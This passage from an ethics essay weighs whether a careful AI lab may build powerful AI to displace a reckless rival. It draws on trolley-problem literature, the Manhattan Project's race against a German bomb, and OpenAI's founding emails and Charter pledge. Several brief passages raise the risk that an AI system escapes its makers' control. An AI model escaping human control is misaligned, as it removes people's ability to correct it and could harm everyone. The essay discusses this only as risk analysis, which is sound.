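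Øverland (2016), in *Why Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility Cannot Save the Doctrine*, criticizes defenders of double effect who rely on the principle. Their doctrine may permit killing several people as a side effect but forbid killing fewer of those same people as a means, which seems perverse. Secondary permissibility would remove this oddity, but Øverland argues that it would do so only by allowing killings that conflict with the spirit of the doctrine.

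Peter Graham has proposed a version that seems to escape Schwartz's objection. *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility* (Pummer, 2022) explains that, on this version, a harm must normally be proportionate to the good it achieves, given how it achieves it, and there must be no acceptable way of achieving the same good with less harm. Paralysing the man is disproportionate because it uses him. Graham excuses this when another way of saving the five would be proportionate and would harm him more. Turning the trolley, which would kill him, is still proportionate even when it is no longer necessary, so it can still excuse paralysing him. But the rival's release is not a proportionate way of saving anyone, so this version doesn't help the lab either.

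### When everyone's prospects improve

That leaves the *ex ante* argument that the lab's plan improves everyone's prospects. Pincione (2007), in *The Trolley Problem as a Problem for Libertarians*, used the same idea to explain why a bystander may turn the trolley. He wanted to show that people who accept this can't easily object to redistributive taxes on the ground that the state may not harm some citizens to help others.

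His explanation is that a policy of turning trolleys is in the interest of all six people before they know which track they will be on, but that the killing also has to come about in the right way, a condition he borrowed from Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. The lab meets the first condition if it is certain to displace the rival, but it seems to fail the second, because its system is a mere means. Preemptive building is therefore wrong on Pincione's account, unless better prospects are enough to justify it on their own.

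Kamm doubts that they are enough even when the killing comes about in the right way. In a variation on her life-support case, a trolley is heading towards eight people, and a bystander can save them by turning it onto one person or onto an empty road. If he turns it onto the road, it will block his only route to five others, whom he could otherwise save. Before anyone knows who will be where, everyone could have reason to want him to keep the road clear, since one person would die instead of five. Kamm still thinks he should block it. In her view, we may sometimes kill a person by turning a threat away from others, but not to protect a means of saving others later. That would count against a lab that released a dangerous system mainly to stay in business, so that it could make later systems safer.

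She also holds that a country under attack may not deflect a missile into a neutral country, even if the missile would kill twenty people there instead of a hundred at home. Countries with no part in the AI race might claim a similar immunity. But the neutral country is safe unless someone deflects the missile, whereas the rival's system already endangers everyone.

The *ex ante* argument may also permit too much. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog essay, presents a version of the footbridge case in which three people are each inside a suitcase. One suitcase is on the bridge and two are on the track, and nobody knows who is in which. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge will save the two people on the track, so it cuts each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three. If improving everyone's prospects is enough to justify an act, we may push someone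 off a bridge as long as we don't know who it is.

Some philosophers accept this. *People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2023) calls their view "ex-ante deontology" and argues that it runs into serious trouble when people make several decisions over time. In one of the blog essay's examples, the suitcase is so heavy that pushing it takes an hour, and after half an hour you will see who is inside. At first, pushing is in everyone's interest. Once you see that it is A, pushing is no longer in A's interest, so the view requires you to stop. You will have frightened A and saved nobody, as you could have predicted from the start. You could avoid this by committing in advance to finish the job, but the same reasoning seems to support committing now to kill one person whenever that saves more, since this would also improve everyone's prospects. Constraints would then disappear.

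Refusing to push is awkward too. In a case by Caspar Hare, a second track and bridge run alongside the first, with three suitcases full of sand arranged in the same way and another train approaching. Button A moves person A to the matching place in the second setup and topples whichever suitcase is on the bridge there. This cuts A's risk of dying from two in three to one in three and affects nobody else. Buttons B and C do the same for B and C. It seems right to press each button, but pressing all three has the same result as pushing the suitcase off the first bridge. Anyone who objects to the push must therefore object to a series of steps that each help one person without hurting anyone.

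The essay concludes that believers in constraints have lost the argument. That conclusion is premature, because a view with awkward implications can still be less awkward than one that lets surgeons kill patients for their organs. But refusing every plan that improves everyone's prospects clearly has a downside.

One of these difficulties doesn't apply to the lab. In the suitcase cases, learning more divides people, because A discovers that A is the one who will die. New information can't divide people in this way if an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. If the lab learned that the rival's system was safe after all, everyone would have the same reason to want the lab to stop. The *ex ante* argument is therefore more convincing for human extinction than for a smaller disaster, such as an attack on one country's power grid, where the lab might discover halfway through which country it was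 endangering.

Another objection concerns what kind of chance the 4% is. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) traces to T. M. Scanlon the contractualist view that an act is right only if it is justifiable to each person. In *One by one*, Steuwer argues for a version that discounts people's complaints about risks only by the objective risk. The person in the suitcase on the bridge is already there, so on this view our ignorance of who it is should not weaken that person's complaint. Much of the uncertainty about AI may also be ignorance. Once a lab has finished a system, whether it will turn on people may largely depend on facts about the system that nobody has discovered. If the lab's system is deadly and the rival's would have been harmless, people have a full complaint against the lab, however good its estimates were.

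Better prospects therefore count heavily in the lab's favour, particularly when everyone would share the same fate. But if the 4% risk came about, the lab would still have killed people who would otherwise have lived. The argument also holds only if the lab takes the safest course open to it. If waiting six months would have reduced its risk to 3% and still displaced the rival, everyone's prospects would have been better if it had waited.

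### Asking the captives

If Jim picks one captive at random and shoots, each captive's chance of dying falls from certainty to 5%. The captives all understand this and are begging him to shoot, which gives him a further reason to do it. Suppose instead that they all told him not to, because they would rather die together than watch a visitor join in. Shooting would improve their odds just as much, yet it seems wrong for him to overrule them. Better odds may be enough when nobody can ask the people at risk, but they are hardly enough when those people refuse.

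Pummer identifies a weaker kind of consent that might suit the lab. In Kamm's case of the man whom rescuers can kill or paralyse, the man might forbid them to harm him but add that, if they do, they should paralyse him. Pummer calls this contrastive consent and thinks the rescuers need it before they may paralyse him. Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, replies that people don't say such things, and that paralysing the man would plainly be permissible even if he had no preference. Graham thinks the most that could be required is that the man not prefer to be killed.

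The public might well give the lab contrastive consent. Many people who want no dangerous AI would presumably accept a 5% risk over a 20% one. But Pummer also describes a murderer deciding whether to freeze or burn his victim. The victim asks him to choose freezing. This request gives him a reason not to burn the victim, but it doesn't make freezing permissible, because neither killing was permissible to begin with. Likewise, people can prefer the careful lab to the reckless rival without permitting either to build.

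Pummer would let rescuers act on the consent that an unconscious person would have given. The public can be asked, though, and a lab with years to prepare could support a vote or a law before it builds. The lab could not get everyone's consent, but the rival has no consent for its 20% either. A democratic decision, which Häggström favours, seems closest to the captives' pleas. The public would still be deciding under pressure, as the captives are, and a lab that helped start the race would, unlike Jim, have helped cause that pressure.

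### The captain's promise

Jim can save the nineteen only because the captain has promised to let them go, but the careful lab has no such promise from its rival. A rival that would keep a pledge like OpenAI's to help a competitor would hardly be reckless.

Even if the captain can't be trusted, shooting doesn't increase the number of deaths. If there is an even chance that he will keep his word, the expected number falls from 20 to 10.5. If he is certainly lying, 20 people die whether Jim shoots or not, although Jim will have killed one of them for nothing. By contrast, the lab makes things worse by building if it is too unlikely to displace its rival.

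Jim also knows that the soldiers are about to fire, and his involvement ends after one shot. The lab is guessing what its rival will do, and it may have to keep releasing new systems to stay ahead. Williams admitted that his examples leave out other courses of action and how people got into their predicament, but a lab has to explain what else it could have done and how it came to be in its position.

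Jim would be in much the same position as the lab if the captain had made him no offer and the soldiers were setting up a device with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone in the town. Jim would then set off his own device, which has a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same, hoping that the soldiers would pack up theirs and leave.

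## Building the atomic bomb because Germany might build one first

The physicists who first proposed an atomic bomb had to guess what a rival would do, whereas a thought experiment can stipulate it. They feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb, and for many of them this fear was the main reason to take part. Germany never came close to having one, and it had surrendered by the time the United States used its own.

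### The case for starting

A month before the war began, Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. He wrote the letter with Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction six years earlier. They asked for a supply of uranium ore, money for experiments and someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, but they did not propose building a weapon. They had little evidence about Germany, only that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized and that a senior official's son was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium research.

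The argument for a weapon came in March 1940 from two refugee physicists in Birmingham. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, estimated that about a pound of separated uranium could explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite and destroy the centre of a big city. They reasoned as follows:

1. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of the bomb, but all the relevant theory was in print, so Germany might well be developing it.
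2. No shelter could protect people on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb would be a threat to use a similar one.
3. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so it would be too late to start once Britain knew that Germany had a bomb.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls concluded that Britain should start producing an atomic bomb as soon as possible, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. They thought the radiation would kill so many civilians that the bomb might be "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country".

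Frisch and Peierls could not wait for proof of a German project, but they suggested looking for evidence of one by watching the uranium mines, looking for German purchases abroad and finding out what was being done by a Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes.

The memorandum led the British government to set up a committee. The committee's report in the summer of 1941 significantly influenced the American programme, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could serve only as consultants to the committee, not as members, so they were already beginning to lose control of their idea.

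Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought of the bomb in February 1939 but tried to forget it because he believed scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. He changed his mind when Germany overran Poland. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had wanted to build the bomb "in order that it should not be used", reasoning that if Hitler had one, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it.

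These fears were reasonable. German scientists had been the first to split the uranium atom. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, scientists were alerting the German Army to uranium's explosive potential by the end of April 1939, and the Army had a research programme by August. Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest physicists alive, had joined by September. Preparing needlessly would waste Britain's money and effort, but being unprepared for a German bomb might lose it the war, so even a modest chance of such a bomb was a strong reason to start. Research alone would also kill nobody, and it left time to stop.

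The weakness in the argument for building the bomb first was that a finished bomb would exist whether or not Germany had one, and someone other than the physicists would decide what to do with it. A few physicists refused to take part from the start. *Shadow of the Bomb*, Marnham's review of a biography of Rotblat, names Max Born and Lise Meitner.

### A race against a project that had stalled

American fears peaked in mid-1942, when the government was deciding whether to move from research to production. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes a memo from that June by Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on the bomb. Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about the German project, but assumed that the Germans were as clever as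 the Americans and had started earlier. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine but also convenient, since Compton wanted his programme to go faster.

Compton was right that the Germans knew about as much as he did. But they thought a bomb would be harder to build than the Americans did, and that same June, just as the American crash programme was starting, Germany decided against one. Haydn Belfield's essay on mistaken arms races, *Are you really in a race?*, gives three reasons. The work would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

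The Allies found this out slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. They could follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and they saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any contrary reports remained unexplained. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress that America was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race to them in the past tense.

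In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe, reached the university at Strasbourg, where several leading German physicists worked. After studying captured papers, questioning scientists and testing river water for radioactivity, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves still does not seem to have been fully convinced until the Allies seized the remaining German equipment and scientists the following spring.

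Groves was right that failing to see a bomb project doesn't prove that there isn't one. But proof is the wrong standard for deciding when to stop, because it is hardly ever available. In the simplified case, the rival is four times as dangerous as the lab, so a lab that is certain to displace it should stop once the chance that it exists falls below 25%. Groves could fairly reply that a bomb in Hitler's hands was far more than four times as dangerous as one in Roosevelt's. If it was a hundred times as dangerous, the threshold would be 1%.

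### Why Rotblat left and his colleagues stayed

Early in 1944, Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the bomb. As soon as he saw how much effort the Americans needed, even with all their resources intact, he realised that Germany was very unlikely to build a bomb first. But he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut, so he stayed.

Rotblat's *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt he was betraying an ally. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave. The head of security at Los Alamos produced a thick file of allegations that he was a Soviet spy. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented,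 but he still had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos because the German threat had gone, although Wellerstein notes that Rotblat's biographer discusses other possible reasons. According to Rotblat, other scientists with a social conscience most often stayed because they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought the majority of scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

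This is one man's recollection after forty years, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave a similar account much earlier. In a farewell speech published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, he listed curiosity, a sense of adventure and the fear that the enemy would get the bomb first among the motives. He said that fear "wore off a little" once it was clear that the Allies would win anyway.

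Some of those who stayed may not have known that Germany had no atomic bomb. Scientists at the Chicago laboratory wrote in June 1945 that they had lived in constant apprehension about German progress until the last day of the war in Europe. Goudsmit had concluded more than five months before that day that there was no German bomb, but the project's secrecy kept its staff from learning this.

### From deterrent to first use

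Germany surrendered in May 1945. A month later, in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, seven of the Chicago scientists, led by the physicist James Franck, argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They expected critics to say that people who had started work on the weapon had no right to object to its use, and answered that they had developed it so quickly because they feared Germany would build one and use it without scruple.

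Someone in the Manhattan Project blotted out the next sentence of the Franck Report. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report*, deciphered it from the original. The scientists feared that an unannounced attack might make other nations see America as "a nascent Germany", though "nascent" is the one word Wellerstein is not sure of.

They also warned that the first bomb would set off an arms race, and that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a panel of scientists advising the government had rejected a demonstration because it believed no technical test would persuade Japan to surrender.

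In July, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers wrote in *A Petition to the President of the United States* that the defeat of Germany had averted the danger of an atomic attack on America. They asked the president not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. According to the Nuclear Museum's page on the petition, neither the president nor the Secretary of War saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The United States bombed Nagasaki three days later. Together the two bombs killed more than 100,000 people.

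Wellerstein thinks it is misleading to say that scientists such as Szilard had a change of heart. The project's purpose had shifted from deterring Germany, which they supported, to a first strike against a country without nuclear weapons, which they opposed. The government, though, probably never shared their original aim. Wellerstein mentions some indications that Roosevelt might have dropped an atomic bomb on Germany if he had had one in early 1945. Perhaps the only people who planned, as Rotblat did, for a bomb that nobody would use were people who had no say in whether to use it.

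### Was the bomb a redirected threat?

The Allies built a weapon of their own rather than redirecting a German one from London to another target. Their project was therefore more like sending a second trolley to stop the first than like diverting the first.

Unlike a second trolley, a deterrent can succeed without hitting anything. If Hitler had built a bomb and the threat of retaliation had stopped him from using it, neither side would have used its bomb. That made the plan of 1940 easier to justify than sending a second trolley, but it was harder to justify in another respect, because the threat could protect London only by endangering German civilians. The doctrine of double effect therefore counts against the plan in a way that it doesn't count against a careful lab, whose plan doesn't rely on endangering anyone.

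Germany turned out to have no bomb to deter. The Allies were like a bystander who gets a second trolley ready, learns that the first one isn't coming, and then sends the second down a different line to deal with another emergency. Defenders of the attack on Japan say that it ended the war sooner and so saved more lives than it took. That may be true, but this argument for killing some people to save others has to be judged without appeal to the German danger that had justified building the bomb.

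The *ex ante* argument, which is the lab's best defence, fails here too. In 1940 a Londoner had good reason to want a British bomb, because it might have reduced the chance of dying from a German one. Someone in Hiroshima had nothing to gain, since no German bomb was ever likely to reach Japan. The Allied bomb endangered people it was not supposed to protect and who had not created the German threat. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would not divide people this way. But if a lab built a powerful system to keep out a reckless rival, found that the rival was far behind, and then sold the system to an army, the people that army attacked could make the same complaint as the people of Hiroshima.

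The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as later saying that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger". He couldn't have known this in 1939, so his regret does not show that he was wrong to write. Continuing the project unchanged after the end of 1944 is much harder to defend, because by then the people in charge had good evidence that the race was over.

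Belfield argues that the scientists' work mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. He doubts that the United States would have spent as much on them in peacetime, and he thinks the Soviet Union built its bomb so quickly because it spied on the American project. He suggests that there might have been a better chance of controlling nuclear weapons if they had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953. This is speculative, and one can also argue that the bomb has made another world war less likely. But on Belfield's account, the project neither hurried nor deterred Germany, and it helped make the Soviet Union a nuclear rival.

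### How writers on AI use the story

The nuclear analogy for AI has prevailed over many others, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. A few months later the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both treated the original project as a model to copy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues in response that a race to build AI far beyond human ability would defeat its own purpose.

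Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, searched a history of the bomb for the scientists' reasons and found them eerily similar to those of AI developers. Some thought the enemy would build the bomb, and others thought it was bound to come anyway. James Chadwick, who later led the British scientists at Los Alamos, said that when he realised in 1941 that the bomb was inevitable, he began taking sleeping pills and never stopped.

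Belfield wants AI researchers to make sure that they are actually in a race. Besides the bomb, he gives the example of the late 1950s, when American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, a secret estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty American missiles. Belfield acknowledges that people can also underestimate a rival, since the Americans had thought that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb. His examples show that frightened and well-informed people can overestimate their rivals for years, though not that people usually do.

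William Saunders used to imagine what he would have done as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. Saunders thinks he might well have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, and hopes that he would have resigned as Rotblat did or signed Szilard's petition. He draws several rules for AI developers from the story:

- Write down in advance the conditions under which you would stop racing, and plan how you would actually do it.
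- Keep checking how close the race is, so that you don't "race your own shadow".
- Try the alternatives first, such as negotiating, or hiring the scientists your rival needs.
- Don't hand power to people whom nobody can hold to account.

The first rule would have helped at Los Alamos, where people put off the question until after the test and then until after the war. On the second, Saunders adds that a competitor may be close behind you only because it copies you, and so might never overtake you. On the third, he wonders whether America could have gathered the physicists capable of building a bomb and then not built one. The fourth comes from what happened to Einstein and Szilard, who helped to start the project but had no power over how it ended. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the more hopeful lesson that scientists have considerable influence, though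 in this case they had it mainly at the beginning.

A lab can use these rules to judge when "better us" has stopped being true, but they don't settle whether it may endanger people before then. They may also guard against the less likely mistake, which is being wrong about whether a serious rival exists. The Allies made that mistake, but AI companies can see one another's products, and Saunders accepts that the leading Western ones are in a fairly close race. A careful lab is more likely to misjudge how reckless its rival is, or what the rival would do if the lab slowed down. Those depend on people's character and intentions, which a lab can't determine by counting chips or data centres.

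### Building a weapon and using it

Someone had to decide to bomb Japan, and the bomb could have stayed in storage instead. That is why it made sense for Szilard to petition the president, and why Frisch and Peierls could recommend building a weapon that they thought Britain might never be able to use.

An AI lab can't separate building a system from using it as easily. Gibbons points out that the harm comes when people use a released system for malicious ends, not from the head of an AI company launching something at a city. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds a danger that is less familiar from earlier arms races: people could lose control of the AI. Then there might be no order to refuse and nobody to petition. A deterrent can also protect people without being used, but a lab can't win its rival's customers with a system it never releases. To displace its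 rival, the lab usually has to release its system and take the risk that Rotblat hoped to avoid by never using the bomb.

This difference favours the lab in one way, because a lab whose system escaped its control would not have meant to hurt anyone, whereas the president ordered the destruction of two cities. But the physicists could say that the president's decision came between their work and the deaths, which a lab that released its own system could not say.

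The bomb did carry one risk of the kind people fear from AI. Before the first test, in July 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. Their calculations suggested that it wouldn't. Saunders would have accepted the test given overwhelming evidence that it was safe, but he thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster would probably have been too high. A correction posted below his essay disputes that the evidence was overwhelming, because Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the calculations until the day of the test. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the Manhattan Project took such chances partly because it misjudged how close its rivals were. If Belfield is right about Heisenberg, the same danger had helped persuade the Germans not to build a bomb.

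## Founding OpenAI so that Google would not be first

The founders of OpenAI compared their plan to the Manhattan Project from the start. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to suggest "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and they announced OpenAI in December.

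Many of the founders' emails became public when Musk sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and others that OpenAI published itself. Both sides had an interest in which emails came out, so the collection may be lopsided. But the emails are better evidence of the founders' reasoning than later interviews, because the founders wrote them to persuade each other, not the public.

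### Altman's argument

Altman's first email puts the case in a few lines. With one unstated step filled in, it runs:

1. It is almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI.
2. If nobody else steps in, Google will probably develop it first.
3. It would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".
4. A new lab could hire many of the fifty or so best researchers, and a nonprofit could hold the technology on behalf of the world.

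The argument is that someone will build AI anyway, so it is better for the founders to do it. Altman didn't explain what was wrong with Google, but his co-founders did in other emails. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, the London lab Google had bought two years earlier, was causing him "extreme mental stress" because it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Ilya Sutskever, a researcher the founders had hired from Google, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, later told Musk that they too feared DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". These are the opinions of competitors who were trying to hire the same people as DeepMind.

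Musk also thought the danger might be close. He guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That is sensible advice for someone who only wants to win, but someone who competes because a rival is dangerous can start an unnecessary race by overestimating that rival.

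The founders had a safer measure available. By June 2015 they had a letter about AI regulation, but Altman proposed holding it back until the lab was under way. He wasn't opposed to regulation, and had promised to support it "aggressively". But if a lab may build AI only as a last resort, it should send such a letter first, because the letter endangers nobody.

They gave some thought to who would control the technology. Altman suggested that he, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires should decide how to use it "for the good of the world" whenever the answer wasn't obvious. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the lab released anything that might compromise humanity's safety. This was a real precaution, but it would let a few directors consent to that risk on behalf of everyone else.

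The launch statement left most of this out. Altman and Musk exchanged drafts of its opening three days beforehand, and those drafts don't mention Google. They describe a nonprofit that would develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity and spread it widely, so that a few people wouldn't control it. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract talent.

### Getting there first and sharing it with everyone

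The founders had two aims that don't fit together well. Altman described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. In an answer he drafted for *Wired* in 2016, which Musk approved, Brockman said many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Displacing a rival means hardly anyone uses its system, but a balance of power needs several strong systems at once. Extra systems may be the remedy if the danger is one company ruling the world, but each adds another chance of disaster if the danger is that AI escapes its makers' control.

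Aiming for a balance of power gives OpenAI a better answer to Kamm than the careful lab had. Kamm's principle seemed to forbid the careful lab's plan because the lab's system made people safe only by causing the rival to give up. But having two equally strong labs is itself the absence of a monopoly, not a cause of it, much as the five people's being out of the trolley's way is itself their safety. So if the threat was a monopoly, Kamm's principle might permit some harm from OpenAI's system for the sake of ending that monopoly. The answer works only for that threat, and doesn't justify adding to the risk of an AI that nobody controls.

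A lab built to stop a dictator can also produce one, and within two years of starting OpenAI its founders feared this of Musk, as they had of Hassabis. In 2017 they discussed turning OpenAI into a company, and Musk wanted initial control, though he said this would change quickly. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the proposed structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They argued that since they had all set out to prevent a dictatorship, it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and he left the board the following February.

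### The pledge to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. A draft announcement from 2019 adds that OpenAI would merge with such an organisation even if its investors got nothing.

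Keeping this promise would be much closer to redirecting a threat than building AI would be, because it adds no second system to the one already under way. If two labs each carry a 5% risk and one steps aside to help the other, the total risk falls from 9.75% to 5%, even if the help achieves nothing. The lab also controls whether it steps aside, so it doesn't have to guess its chance of displacing a rival.

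However, the pledge doesn't apply to a reckless rival. Founders who expected a dictatorship from DeepMind were unlikely to call it value-aligned, so the pledge probably didn't cover the lab they had set out to beat. OpenAI would also decide whether another project was careful enough and close enough to qualify, and it would have strong commercial reasons to say no. Until it says yes, the Charter commits it to staying at the cutting edge, on the ground that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

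It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the pledge. The Charter was still on its website in August 2026. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, in which critics compare versions of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, lists the pledge as surviving along with the rest of the Charter. But Altman (2026) left it out of the five principles he set out in April in *Our principles*, and Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman now expects only "periods" in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He names no trigger for these periods, and they don't involve giving up the race. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't mention the pledge.

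If OpenAI quietly drops the pledge, anyone who worked for the company or tolerated it because of that pledge has much the same complaint as the picnickers who relied on the mayor's guarantee in Thomson's example.

### What competing with Google did to OpenAI

The founders expected a nonprofit to be safer than Google because it wouldn't need to make money. But competing with Google was expensive. Before the launch, Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment so that OpenAI wouldn't sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. In December 2018 he put its chance of being relevant at zero unless it changed dramatically, and said it needed billions of dollars a year. A few months later OpenAI set up a company whose first investors could earn up to a hundred times their money.

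This suggests that a lab's safety advantage may shrink while it races. It doesn't show that OpenAI's systems became more dangerous, because a lab can seek profit without being reckless. The simplified case assumes that the careful lab's own risk stays at 5%. If the race raised it to 10%, the break-even chance of displacement would rise from about 37% to about 56%.

Musk's lawsuit might have tested whether OpenAI had abandoned its purpose. He had put $38 million into the organization. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he accused Altman and his deputy of turning to money-making behind his back. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Google was also the founders' reason for creating a nonprofit.

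In May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about time limits, so the court never decided who was right. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes the judge as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, which may make it hard for him to win an appeal.

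Musk founded a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit a tactic to slow a rival, which he denied, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. His companies have a separate case against OpenAI, which a jury in Fort Worth will hear in March 2027. They accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026). Apple settled in September. Neither case is about whether it was permissible to found OpenAI, but the first has supplied much of the evidence on that question.

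### Google stayed in the race

OpenAI's first effect was a bidding war with Google's DeepMind over staff, and it did not displace Google. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000.

OpenAI then gave its rival some help by publishing its research. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that publishing AI research might increase the risk to the world. Sutskever answered that OpenAI could become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment. In July 2017 he reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, who had left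 OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, told Musk that a lab too small to compete with Google might be "making things worse" by publishing, because Google could copy any advance at once and run it on far more computers.

The largest effect probably came from ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design ChatGPT is based on, and Google had its own chatbot but hadn't released it widely. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, merged its two main AI labs in April and launched its Gemini models in December. These steps were roughly the opposite of what Google would have done if OpenAI had displaced it.

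OpenAI also became a source of new rivals. Several of its senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI two years later. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI in turn distrusted OpenAI. At the end of 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have leading systems.

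These founders could all have been right, if each new lab was more careful than the one it distrusted. But the total risk can still rise with each new lab. Four labs that each carry an independent 5% risk have a combined risk of about 18.5%, nearly as much as the reckless rival on its own.

The founders had more success with their other aim, since no single company has advanced AI to itself. Altman and Brockman still defend that aim in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, where they write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and "drives progress". If competition does drive progress, adding a strong competitor probably brought more powerful systems closer, for better or worse. Altman and Brockman can't easily credit OpenAI with helping to prevent a concentration of power while denying that it sped up AI development.

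### What Google would have done without OpenAI

OpenAI's defenders reply that Google would have advanced anyway. It had the money, the chips and many of the best researchers. Karpathy noted in 2018 that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, while the strongest universities had each submitted twenty or thirty. On this view, OpenAI made the public aware of this progress sooner. Altman calls the strategy iterative deployment and argues that society needs time to encounter, understand and adapt to each level of AI in turn. If Google had kept its systems private, it might later have surprised everyone with something far more powerful.

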